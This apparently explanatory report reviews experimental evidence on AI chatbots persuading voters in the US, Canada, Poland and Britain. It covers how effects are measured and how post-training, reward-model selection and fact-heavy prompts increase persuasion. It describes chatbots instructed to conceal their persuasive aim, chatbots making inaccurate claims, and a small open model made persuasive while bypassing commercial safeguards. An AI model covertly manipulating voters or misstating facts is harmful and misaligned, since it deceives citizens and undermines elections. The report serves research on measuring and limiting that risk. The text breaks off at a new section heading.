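# AI Persuasion and Elections: The Evidence, and How Developers Measure and Limit the Risk

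## How persuasion could reach an election result

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or how they act. In politics, the main concern is language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write messages and hold conversations. A campaign, a foreign government or a private group could use one to write advertisements or to argue with voters one at a time. Many experiments have found that political opinions shift after such exchanges. But there are several steps between an opinion given in a survey and a vote, and an election result depends on all of them.

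A chatbot is a language model used in conversation. ChatGPT, for example, combines OpenAI's models with a chat interface and other components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build language models in stages. During pre-training, a model learns patterns of language and a great deal of information from a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind they prefer. Post-training matters for persuasion because a developer can reward almost any quality it can score, including how far an answer moves the reader's opinion.

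### Persuasion, manipulation and false content

Persuasion, broadly defined, is any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two forms of it, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting information. The study treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. It excludes coercion because coercion works by restricting someone's choices.

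The line between legitimate persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Suppose a campaign pays for a chatbot that cites only accurate facts but never discloses who is paying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding, and hiding the sponsor seems to fit that description. The case is less clear under the Google DeepMind definitions. It isn't rational persuasion, because the goal isn't transparent, but the voter's reasoning may be unimpaired. The safety report notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends.

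Content can be false or fabricated without being used to manipulate people, and a selection of true facts can mislead. A language model can state something false without anyone intending it, an error that researchers call a hallucination. A deepfake, a fabricated recording or image of a real person, may fool nobody or may change no one's vote. Counting false items therefore reveals little about persuasion, and measuring opinion change does not show whether the influence was fair. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a changed belief could follow from manipulative cues, ordinary argument or both.

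### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomized survey experiments. Researchers ask participants an opinion question, then randomly assign them to talk with a chatbot or to a control group that does something else, such as watching a video on an unrelated subject. Afterwards, everyone answers the question again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, prior views and everything else, so that difference comes from either the chatbot or luck.

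In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 people rate their support for a new railway from 0 to 100, and half of them, chosen at random, discuss it with a chatbot that argues in favor.

| Average support | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group (1,000 people) | 48 | 55 | 52 |
| Control group (1,000 people) | 48 | 50 | 50 |

The chatbot group's average rose by seven points, but the control group's rose by two without any chatbot, perhaps because of something in the news. The persuasive effect is the difference, five scale points. A month later the difference was two points, so 40 percent of the initial effect had persisted. Some of the measured effect could be due to chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval around the initial effect runs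 from roughly 2.8 to 7.2 points. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer usually narrows that range.

A scale point is one step on the opinion scale, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of votes. An average shift of five points could mean that everyone moved by five, or that one person in ten moved by fifty. Researchers therefore often report a second figure, the share of people who end up in favor. If that share is 50 percent in the chatbot group and 46 percent in the control group, the effect is four percentage points, or four people in a hundred.

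The meaning of a measured effect also depends on what the control group saw. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed their control group an unrelated video, so they measured the whole effect of a conversation. They also questioned participants again five weeks later, which gives some idea of how long the effect lasts. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already leaned toward one side, so they measured only what a conversation adds to slanted reading. That will normally be smaller than the whole effect.

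A cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems, but this doesn't measure whether it changes their minds. Someone can admire an argument for a position they already hold without changing their view, or find a message irritating and still move closer to its position. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for resting an earlier risk assessment mainly on such ratings, and argue that perceived and actual effectiveness rarely go together. But a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes across 40 cases, and concluded that ratings are useful for choosing messages.

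People who rated a message highly also tended to hold attitudes closer to it, but that correlation would also appear if they had agreed with it from the start. Even when ratings and attitudes correlate within each audience, the message with higher ratings can persuade fewer people. A campaign choosing between two messages, or a developer comparing two models, needs a control group to find out which one persuades more people.

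### From a conversation to a result

For a chatbot to alter an election, voters first have to encounter it. The conversation then has to change an opinion, and that change has to last until election day and alter a vote or a decision about whether to vote. Meanwhile, opponents are making their own case. The effects of these steps multiply, so a large effect at one step can change the result very little if the effect at another is small.

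Political scientists have long split the beginning of this chain into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) extended this model to citizens who hear two opposing streams of messages, and Zaller's 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, built a full theory of public opinion around it. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, quote the book's main principles. The more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. When people give an opinion in a survey, they average over the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

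People who follow politics hear the most political messages and are best equipped to reject those that oppose their views, while people who might be easier to persuade seldom hear them. A survey experiment reaches both groups by paying people to take part. And if people's opinions depend most on what they have considered recently, a question asked a minute after the conversation will measure the effect near its peak.

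Estimates of how much smaller a persuasive effect would be outside a survey experiment are largely guesswork. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how the effect of a video in their survey experiment would carry over to YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was about 14 percent of the survey effect, with guesses from 1 to 60 percent. These guesses may not carry over to chatbots, because a voter who chooses to talk to one may pay closer attention than a voter waiting for an advertisement to end. But a campaign must first get voters into a conversation, and the cost of doing so is a major obstacle to turning a laboratory result into a campaign tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distributing content often costs more than producing it.

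Even a lasting change of opinion on an issue may not change how a person votes. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues and then give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate. Partly in response to this work, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, conceded that his theory of twenty years earlier had overstated the importance of the opinions it explained, though he still judged its core sound. An experiment that shifts views on immigration or the minimum wage does not therefore show that it shifts votes. Turnout can also matter. A persuaded voter who stays home adds no vote, and a campaign can gain votes without changing any minds by getting more of its own supporters to the polls.

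### What ordinary campaigning achieves

The record of campaigns' mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements gives a baseline for judging how well chatbots persuade voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017, in print 2018) pooled 40 field experiments, most of them randomized, in which campaigns contacted voters. They added nine studies of their own with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. These nine studies increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and six of them took place in the last two months before the 2016 election.

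For contact within two months of a general election, the pooled effect on the vote was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess was that contact won over about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate was one in 175. The average effect in the nine new studies was zero. This is striking because canvassers hold actual conversations. Following a script, they asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then argued from it, much as a campaign might instruct a chatbot to do.

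Earlier contact with voters looked more effective, but only when researchers measured the effect soon afterward. In one experiment that Kalla and Broockman included, television advertisements shown far from election day initially moved voters by 5.4 percentage points, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero when researchers measured it later. A mail experiment showed the same pattern.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the end of a general election, voters have already absorbed most of the information they care to keep, have heard both sides, and can rely on the party label. Persuasion should be easier without that label, which fits the pooled effect of 3.2 percentage points in ballot measure campaigns. They also report effects in primaries, but the evidence is weaker. The average was 4.5 points, based on seven estimates, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 10.4. If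 their explanation is right, a chatbot arguing for a well-known candidate in October faces the same obstacles as a canvasser, unless it can tell voters something they haven't heard.

One notable exception in general elections was Working America, which ran experiments early in the campaign to find which kinds of voters responded, and then concentrated on them. In a plain-language summary, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. This approach took money and skill, and it worked only in some elections.

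Political advertisements also had small effects in experiments where viewers had no choice about watching. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Over 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned new samples of Americans to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. The campaign advertisements moved opinion of the targeted candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

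Coppock and colleagues found little sign that these averages hide large effects on some people and opposite effects on others. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did residents of battleground and safe states, and attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. A later errata note corrects eight numbers in the article, but neither of the two averages. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect when they measured actual votes. In their randomized field experiment, online advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times had only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote in the precincts studied.

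Small effects can still decide a close race. Coppock made this point in a Yale University press release, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), calling the effects of the 2016 advertisements small but detectable. They were detectable for the candidates' favorability but not for voting intention. In a two-candidate contest, each voter who changes sides shifts the margin by two votes, so a candidate who trails by 0.2 percentage points would tie if one voter in 1,000 switched. Even Kalla and Broockman's estimate of one in 800 would be enough to close that gap, if a campaign could reach the whole electorate and its opponents did not respond. Experiments are poorly suited to ruling out effects of this size. In an evenly divided electorate, a simple comparison of two groups would need around two million people in each to distinguish a shift of one in 1,000 from chance.

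## Chatbots arguing for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland

Advertisements and canvassers had barely moved voters' opinions of presidential candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change those opinions more. They ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Voters talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Those who opposed that candidate became more favorable by a few points on a 100-point scale in the United States, and by about ten points in Canada and Poland.

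### How the experiments worked

The US experiment had 2,306 participants and ran in late August and early September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Participants rated their preference for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, explained that preference in writing, and estimated how likely they were to vote. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that the researchers passed the written explanations to the chatbot, which could fit its arguments to each person.

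The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot over about six minutes. Participants then gave their ratings again, and the researchers followed up with them more than a month later.

The chatbots ran on models that anyone could use, including versions of ChatGPT. Czarnek, a psychologist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, said in Radio Kraków's *AI w kampanii wyborczej. Czy politycy sięgną po chatboty?* that the team had not needed to try very hard. The researchers told the models to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the other person's views. Some conversations dealt with the candidates' policies and others with their personalities. The US chatbots also had the task of making their candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's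 supporters less likely to.

The Canadian and Polish experiments followed the same plan but took place much closer to election day.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Time before the election | About two months | The last week | The last two weeks |
| Candidates | Kamala Harris, Donald Trump | Mark Carney, Pierre Poilievre | Rafał Trzaskowski, Karol Nawrocki |
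| Average shift among opponents, in scale points | 3.9 (Trump supporters), 1.5 or 2.3 (Harris supporters) | About 10 | About 10 |
| People who went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them | About 1 in 25 | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |

In a smaller experiment with about 500 people, chatbots moved opinion by roughly 10 to 14 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

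### How far opinions moved

Most published accounts report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The reported effect of the pro-Trump chatbot on likely Harris voters was smaller, but accounts disagree about its size. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University news release, reports 1.51 points. Czarnek gave the figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, but she was describing conversations about specific political issues.

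People who already favored the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favorable. This is partly to be expected, because someone who starts at 95 on the scale has little room to move up. But it also suggests that the chatbots were better at softening opposition than at rallying supporters. Vargiu and Nai (2025) read the result this way in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the study. They put the average effect across all participants in the US experiment at two to three points.

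About a third of the effect remained after a month. If that proportion holds for Trump supporters, their 3.9-point shift shrank to about 1.3 points. Vargiu and Nai take the remaining effect as evidence that such shifts are not just fleeting. It is also some evidence that people didn't change their answers just to please the researchers, since the urge to please should be weaker a month later. But a campaign that held these conversations in early September would have had little of the effect left by November.

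The news release describes the US shift as roughly four times the effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Czarnek told Radio Kraków that the team took the advertising figures from earlier studies and did not test chatbots and advertisements side by side. The samples, questions and timing therefore differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

### Why the effects were larger outside the United States

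David Rand, a senior author of the study, attributes the gap between countries mainly to what voters already knew. He told 404 Media that Harris and Trump were both very familiar and that American media give people a great deal of information about the candidates, while a Canadian campaign starts only shortly before the vote. If chatbots persuade by supplying arguments and evidence, voters who have already heard most of them should be harder to persuade.

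Czarnek emphasizes the party system instead. She told Radio Kraków that voters in a two-party country are more polarized and more used to political messages. Canada and Poland have several parties, so more people stand between the two largest camps and can move toward either.

The Massachusetts experiment is evidence for Rand's explanation, or at least against the idea that Americans are harder to persuade in general. On a question with no candidate or party label, Americans moved as far as Canadians and Poles did. Kalla and Broockman found the same contrast between ballot measures and general elections in ordinary campaigning. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, which also fits Rand's explanation.

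Kalla and Broockman argue that voters become harder to persuade as election day approaches, but the chatbots had large effects in the last two weeks of the Canadian and Polish campaigns and small ones two months before the American vote. The chatbots may have told Canadians and Poles things they hadn't heard even that late in the campaign, or something else about those countries may matter more than timing. Researchers could not randomly assign people to a country or party system, so both explanations are guesses made after the results were in. The Massachusetts sample was also small.

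### What happened without facts

In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested chatbots that they had forbidden to use facts and data. The effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. A ten-point shift would therefore shrink to fewer than five points in Canada and about two in Poland.

In the US experiment, conversations about policy persuaded people more than conversations about personality. The researchers also classified the chatbots' messages by 27 rhetorical strategies, and Vargiu and Nai report that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less common and less persuasive. The chatbots were often polite, and Czarnek said that efforts to build rapport were also associated with successful persuasion.

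The comparison of strategies is weaker evidence than the test without facts, because the researchers did not assign the strategies at random. A chatbot may offer more evidence to someone who is already receptive. But a model that may not mention any fact about a candidate's record has to argue in generalities, so some of the persuasion lost in the test could come from vague and repetitive arguments rather than from the missing facts themselves. The later British experiments with 19 models examined the role of information more directly.

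### Errors on the right

Lin and colleagues used another AI model to check the chatbots' claims, after comparing its judgments with those of professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the opponent. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people found the same difference, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects bias in the AI fact-checker.

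The difference was largest in the United States, and Rand singled out the pro-Trump chatbot for its many inaccurate claims. Czarnek said the difference was smaller in Canada and Poland. The labels "left" and "right" fit some of these contests only loosely, since Trzaskowski's Civic Coalition is centrist.

The researchers think the models picked up the imbalance from their training data. Earlier research found that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information than left-leaning ones, so a model trained on internet text would learn more false claims from the right. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. A chatbot told to argue for a candidate might also repeat what that candidate says, in which case its accuracy would depend more on the candidate than on the political side. Each country had only one right-leaning candidate, which makes it impossible to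 separate the effect of the candidate from the effect of the political side.

Czarnek said that the chatbots' accuracy and persuasiveness were uncorrelated, so false claims neither helped nor hurt. The models made some false claims even though the researchers had instructed them to be factual, and people in the less accurate conversations showed no sign of discounting what they were told. A campaign would therefore have little reason to correct its chatbot's errors unless journalists or opponents caught them. Rand pointed out in the Cornell release that a count of false claims leaves out arguments that mislead by omission.

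### From a preference scale to a vote

Lin and colleagues report as their main result that "dialogues with language models can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's notice on the study, 2025). They measured intentions by asking people how they planned to vote, and did not observe how they voted.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means full support for Harris, for example, still supports Trump. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist at Purdue University who did not take part in the study, told the magazine that a chatbot makes people feel warmer toward the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

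Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one in 25 Americans, and about one in ten Canadians and Poles, went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. One Trump supporter told the chatbot that Harris was starting to look "really trustworthy" and that they might vote for her. In *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*, Wilkins splits the US figure into one in 21 for the Harris chatbot and one in 35 for the Trump chatbot. Wilkins treats these as shares of all participants, but they are more naturally read as shares of those who did not already support the candidate, since only those people could switch.

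One in 25 is far more than the one voter in 800 whom ordinary campaign contact won over in Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate. But their estimate came from campaigns contacting voters in the field, while the chatbot figure came from volunteers who had just finished a conversation. If a campaign persuaded 100,000 of its opponent's supporters to talk to its chatbot and one in 25 switched, 4,000 people would change sides. If switching faded at the same rate as the ratings, about 1,300 of them would still be on the new side a month later, changing the margin by about 2,700 votes. This could decide a very close state, but only if all 100,000 agreed to the conversation.

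The experiments didn't test whether people would agree to talk to a chatbot in everyday life, because the participants had volunteered for a study. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside an experiment. Rand accepts the point, and the Cornell release calls engagement a high bar to clear. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, lists participants' self-selection and the lack of any measure of real voting among the study's limits.

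Each participant also heard only one side. In an actual campaign, the rival would have a chatbot too, or at least advertisements and news coverage with the opposite message. The US results suggest that if both parties reached equal numbers of each other's supporters, much of the movement would cancel out, because Harris would gain 3.9 points among Trump supporters and lose 1.5 or 2.3 among her own. This calculation assumes that nobody hears both chatbots. No group in the study did, and people who can compare two sets of arguments may respond quite differently.

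*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that in other fields, effects on attitudes and behavior do not always match. Lin and colleagues' strongest reply to these concerns is that their results were consistent across three countries with different electoral systems. Rand described the US result to Scientific American as "not a huge effect" but larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

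### Whether people knew what the chatbot wanted

The experiments may also have understated how persuasive a chatbot could be. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A campaign or a foreign government could hide that intent. Two studies from 2026 indicate how much knowing about it changes the chatbot's influence.

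In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in a group that saw no label and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, so the label made practically no difference. Nearly everyone in both groups had realized they were talking to an AI anyway. A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

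Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a similar reduction with a gentler warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may select information to suit one side. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by about 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60 percent). When the results were pooled in scale points instead, the reduction was about two points out of 100. In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no clear extra protection.

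If Lin and colleagues' participants were on their guard in the same way, a chatbot that hides its purpose might shift voters' views more than the experiments found. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, also thinks the real effects could be larger. He told Science Media Centre Spain that the measured effects are probably conservative because the experiments measured brief conversations, while real exposure to AI is continuous.

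This result does not justify doubling the American figures. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group was told that the chatbot had been instructed to deceive them, which is a stronger reason for suspicion than a notice that it will argue for a candidate. The researchers also chose policy issues on which an earlier study had found large effects. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, while a suspicious voter at home can close the window. A chatbot with a hidden purpose avoids some of that suspicion, but it still has to bring up politics with someone who may be using it for something else.

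### Whether a reputation for bias weakens a chatbot

Campaigns can also attack a chatbot's credibility. Donald Trump has called AI "woke," and some on the left distrust AI companies because of their executives' donations. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how such attacks affect a chatbot's persuasiveness. In December 2025 and early January 2026, 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

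Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw a blank screen. The second read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to keep them balanced. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read the same claim and saw evidence tying OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. Democrats saw him with Trump and read about his donation to Trump's inaugural fund, while Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi and read about his donations to Democrats.

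Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message, 0.93 among those who read only about the training data, and 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The shorter message thus reduced persuasion by 23 percent and the longer one by 28 percent (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). The longer message also lowered the share of people who completely gave up their mistaken belief from 34 to 22 percent. Democrats and Republicans did not clearly differ.

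The general caution about bias had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it roughly halved attitude change, probably because it mentioned an intention to persuade. The caution in this experiment described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct. People seem to resist when they suspect a motive or an opposing side, not simply when they hear that the technology is imperfect. The two studies also used different topics and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

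In the transcripts, participants who read the strongest message resisted by writing more and arguing back more than the others. Even so, most of the persuasive effect remained, and ChatGPT changed the minds of many people who had just read that it favored the other party.

An opposing campaign could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive by convincing voters that it is partisan, but probably could not eliminate its effect. It is hard to tell how much this would change Lin and colleagues' results. Their chatbot openly argued for one candidate, so participants on the other side already had reason to think it was against them. Also, DiGiuseppe and Robison's topics had an answer that most economists accept, unlike a choice between presidential candidates.

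## What makes a chatbot persuasive: the British experiments with 19 models

In Canada and Poland, chatbots lost more than half of their effect on voters when they could not use facts. This suggested that facts help make chatbots persuasive, but Lin and colleagues used ready-made models and made little effort to improve them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied the model, its post-training, its instructions and its knowledge of the other person, and measured how much each change added to persuasion. Post-training and instructions added the most, while larger models and personalized arguments added less. The changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually also made them less accurate.

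### Three experiments on 707 issues

The researchers came from five universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three online experiments with British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom joined more than one experiment. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) mentions nearly 77,000 participants, as did the *Science* article until the journal corrected the wording in February 2026.

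The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 707 political positions, for example that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated the position on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The researchers averaged the three ratings. Most participants then talked with a language model that argued for the position, whether or not they already agreed with it. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats and dogs or working from home. Afterwards, everyone rated the position again. Hackenburg and colleagues use "percentage point" to mean one point on the 0-to-100 scale.

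On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the position. The pro-Harris chatbot had moved Trump supporters by only 3.9 points, but those voters already knew both candidates well. They also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas the British chatbots were instructed to hide that aim.

### Conversations and single messages

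In two of the experiments, some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. A message from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. The article reports this advantage as 41 percent, but 2.9 is about 48 percent of 6.1. A message from GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model from early 2025, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it by 3.6 points more, an advantage of 52 percent.

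This comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction. The persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns, though participants could stop after two turns without losing pay. They therefore spent more time on the subject and met more arguments than people who read a 200-word message. A longer message might have closed part of the gap. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found in two smaller American experiments that interaction had little advantage over a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose sample was much larger, consider the question settled for the immediate effect.

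Conversation's advantage over the static message was gone a month later. When the researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again, 36 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained from one round of conversations and 42 percent from another, slightly more than the third that Lin and colleagues had found. But about half of the static message's effect remained. In the round that included both formats, the effect of conversation fell from 8.8 to 3.2 points and that of the message from 6.1 to 3.0. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a point or more, and the researchers followed up only one model. Still, a campaign that reaches voters weeks before an election might do about as well with a short text as with a chatbot, provided that people read it.

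### Larger models

Developers make a model larger by giving it more parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and usually by training it on more text. Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by the amount of computing used in pre-training. Their smallest model was a version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with half a billion parameters. The largest was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, whose pre-training took an estimated 64,000 times as much computing.

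To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the researchers gave ten open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.8 points. The smallest model moved opinion by 1.2 points, and the largest, a version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion parameters, moved it by 8.7. Across all the models, including commercial ones, a tenfold increase added 1.6 points (95 percent interval 1.1 to 2.1).

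The pattern largely disappeared among models that AI companies had post-trained themselves, where the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Companies post-train their models in different and mostly undisclosed ways, which can outweigh a difference in size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved it by 8.6. Across all conversations with the two versions in the third experiment, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing.

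Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the 3.5 points to post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on what OpenAI changed between the versions, and OpenAI has not made its methods public. The estimates of scale are also rough. The article's main table gives a figure for the computing behind GPT-4o that is about a quarter of the one in its supplement. An error of that size matters little when comparing models that differ by a factor of thousands, but it makes comparisons among the largest models less reliable.

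### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive, first by imitation. From the first experiment, they selected about 9,000 conversations in which people's views had shifted more than their background and earlier views would predict. They then trained two Llama models to produce similar text. This increased persuasion by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

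Their other method used a reward model, a separate model that scores text. They trained a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 earlier conversations and their outcomes to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuaded the person would be at the end. In the later experiments, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies to each message from a participant, and the participant saw only the draft that the reward model scored highest. This method left the chatbot itself unchanged and added 2.3 points to the effect of the Llama models, which averaged 7.3 points without it.

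The experiments do not show why selection worked and imitation failed. One likely reason is that persuasion depends heavily on the person being persuaded. A conversation may succeed because the participant was already open to the argument, so a model that copies it learns little about what would persuade somebody else. Imitation also trains a model only on successes, while the reward model learned from failures too and compared several replies to the same person at the same moment. Even if it was only modestly good at telling better replies from worse ones, the gains could add up over seven turns.

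The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding an average of 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more consistent, so choosing among them with the reward model makes less difference.

With the reward model's help, the smaller of the two Llama models moved opinion by 9.0 points, slightly more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o did in the same experiment. That Llama has eight billion parameters and can run on a laptop. The researchers conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the reward model was a customized GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, so the small model had a large commercial model's help with every reply. Anyone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need an open reward model, and the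 experiments did not test one.

### Instructions to use facts

Before each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts, or sets of instructions, chosen at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from campaigning and psychology, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or pointing out that other people agree. One described deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about a person's views and listens before offering arguments. The information prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, especially those the person was unlikely to know.

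The information prompt worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. A mixture of all the techniques added 1.4 points to the basic prompt's effect, and a debating style added 1.3. Storytelling and appeals to what others think made no difference, while moral appeals reduced the effect by 0.8 points and deep canvassing reduced it by 1.5. In the first round of conversations, though, the debating style did better than the information prompt, and a later study of chatbots and campaign advertisements did not reproduce the information prompt's advantage.

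Listening and storytelling may still work well when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that participants may see an AI as less empathetic than a human canvasser. The storytelling prompt also told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, an odd claim for a chatbot to make.

The article's two headline figures, 51 and 27 percent, are relative increases in the average effect, not shares of people persuaded. The 27 percent is how much more persuasive the information prompt was than the basic prompt. The 51 percent matches the gain from using the reward model with the smaller Llama, which had the weakest effect to begin with.

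| Change | Effect without it (scale points) | Effect with it (scale points) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 8.3 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Reward model, Llama with 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.0 | 51% |
| Reward model, Llama with 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 | 28% |
| Reward model, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 10.5 | 11.8 | 12% |
| Reward model, GPT-4o of March 2025 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 8% |

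### The number of claims

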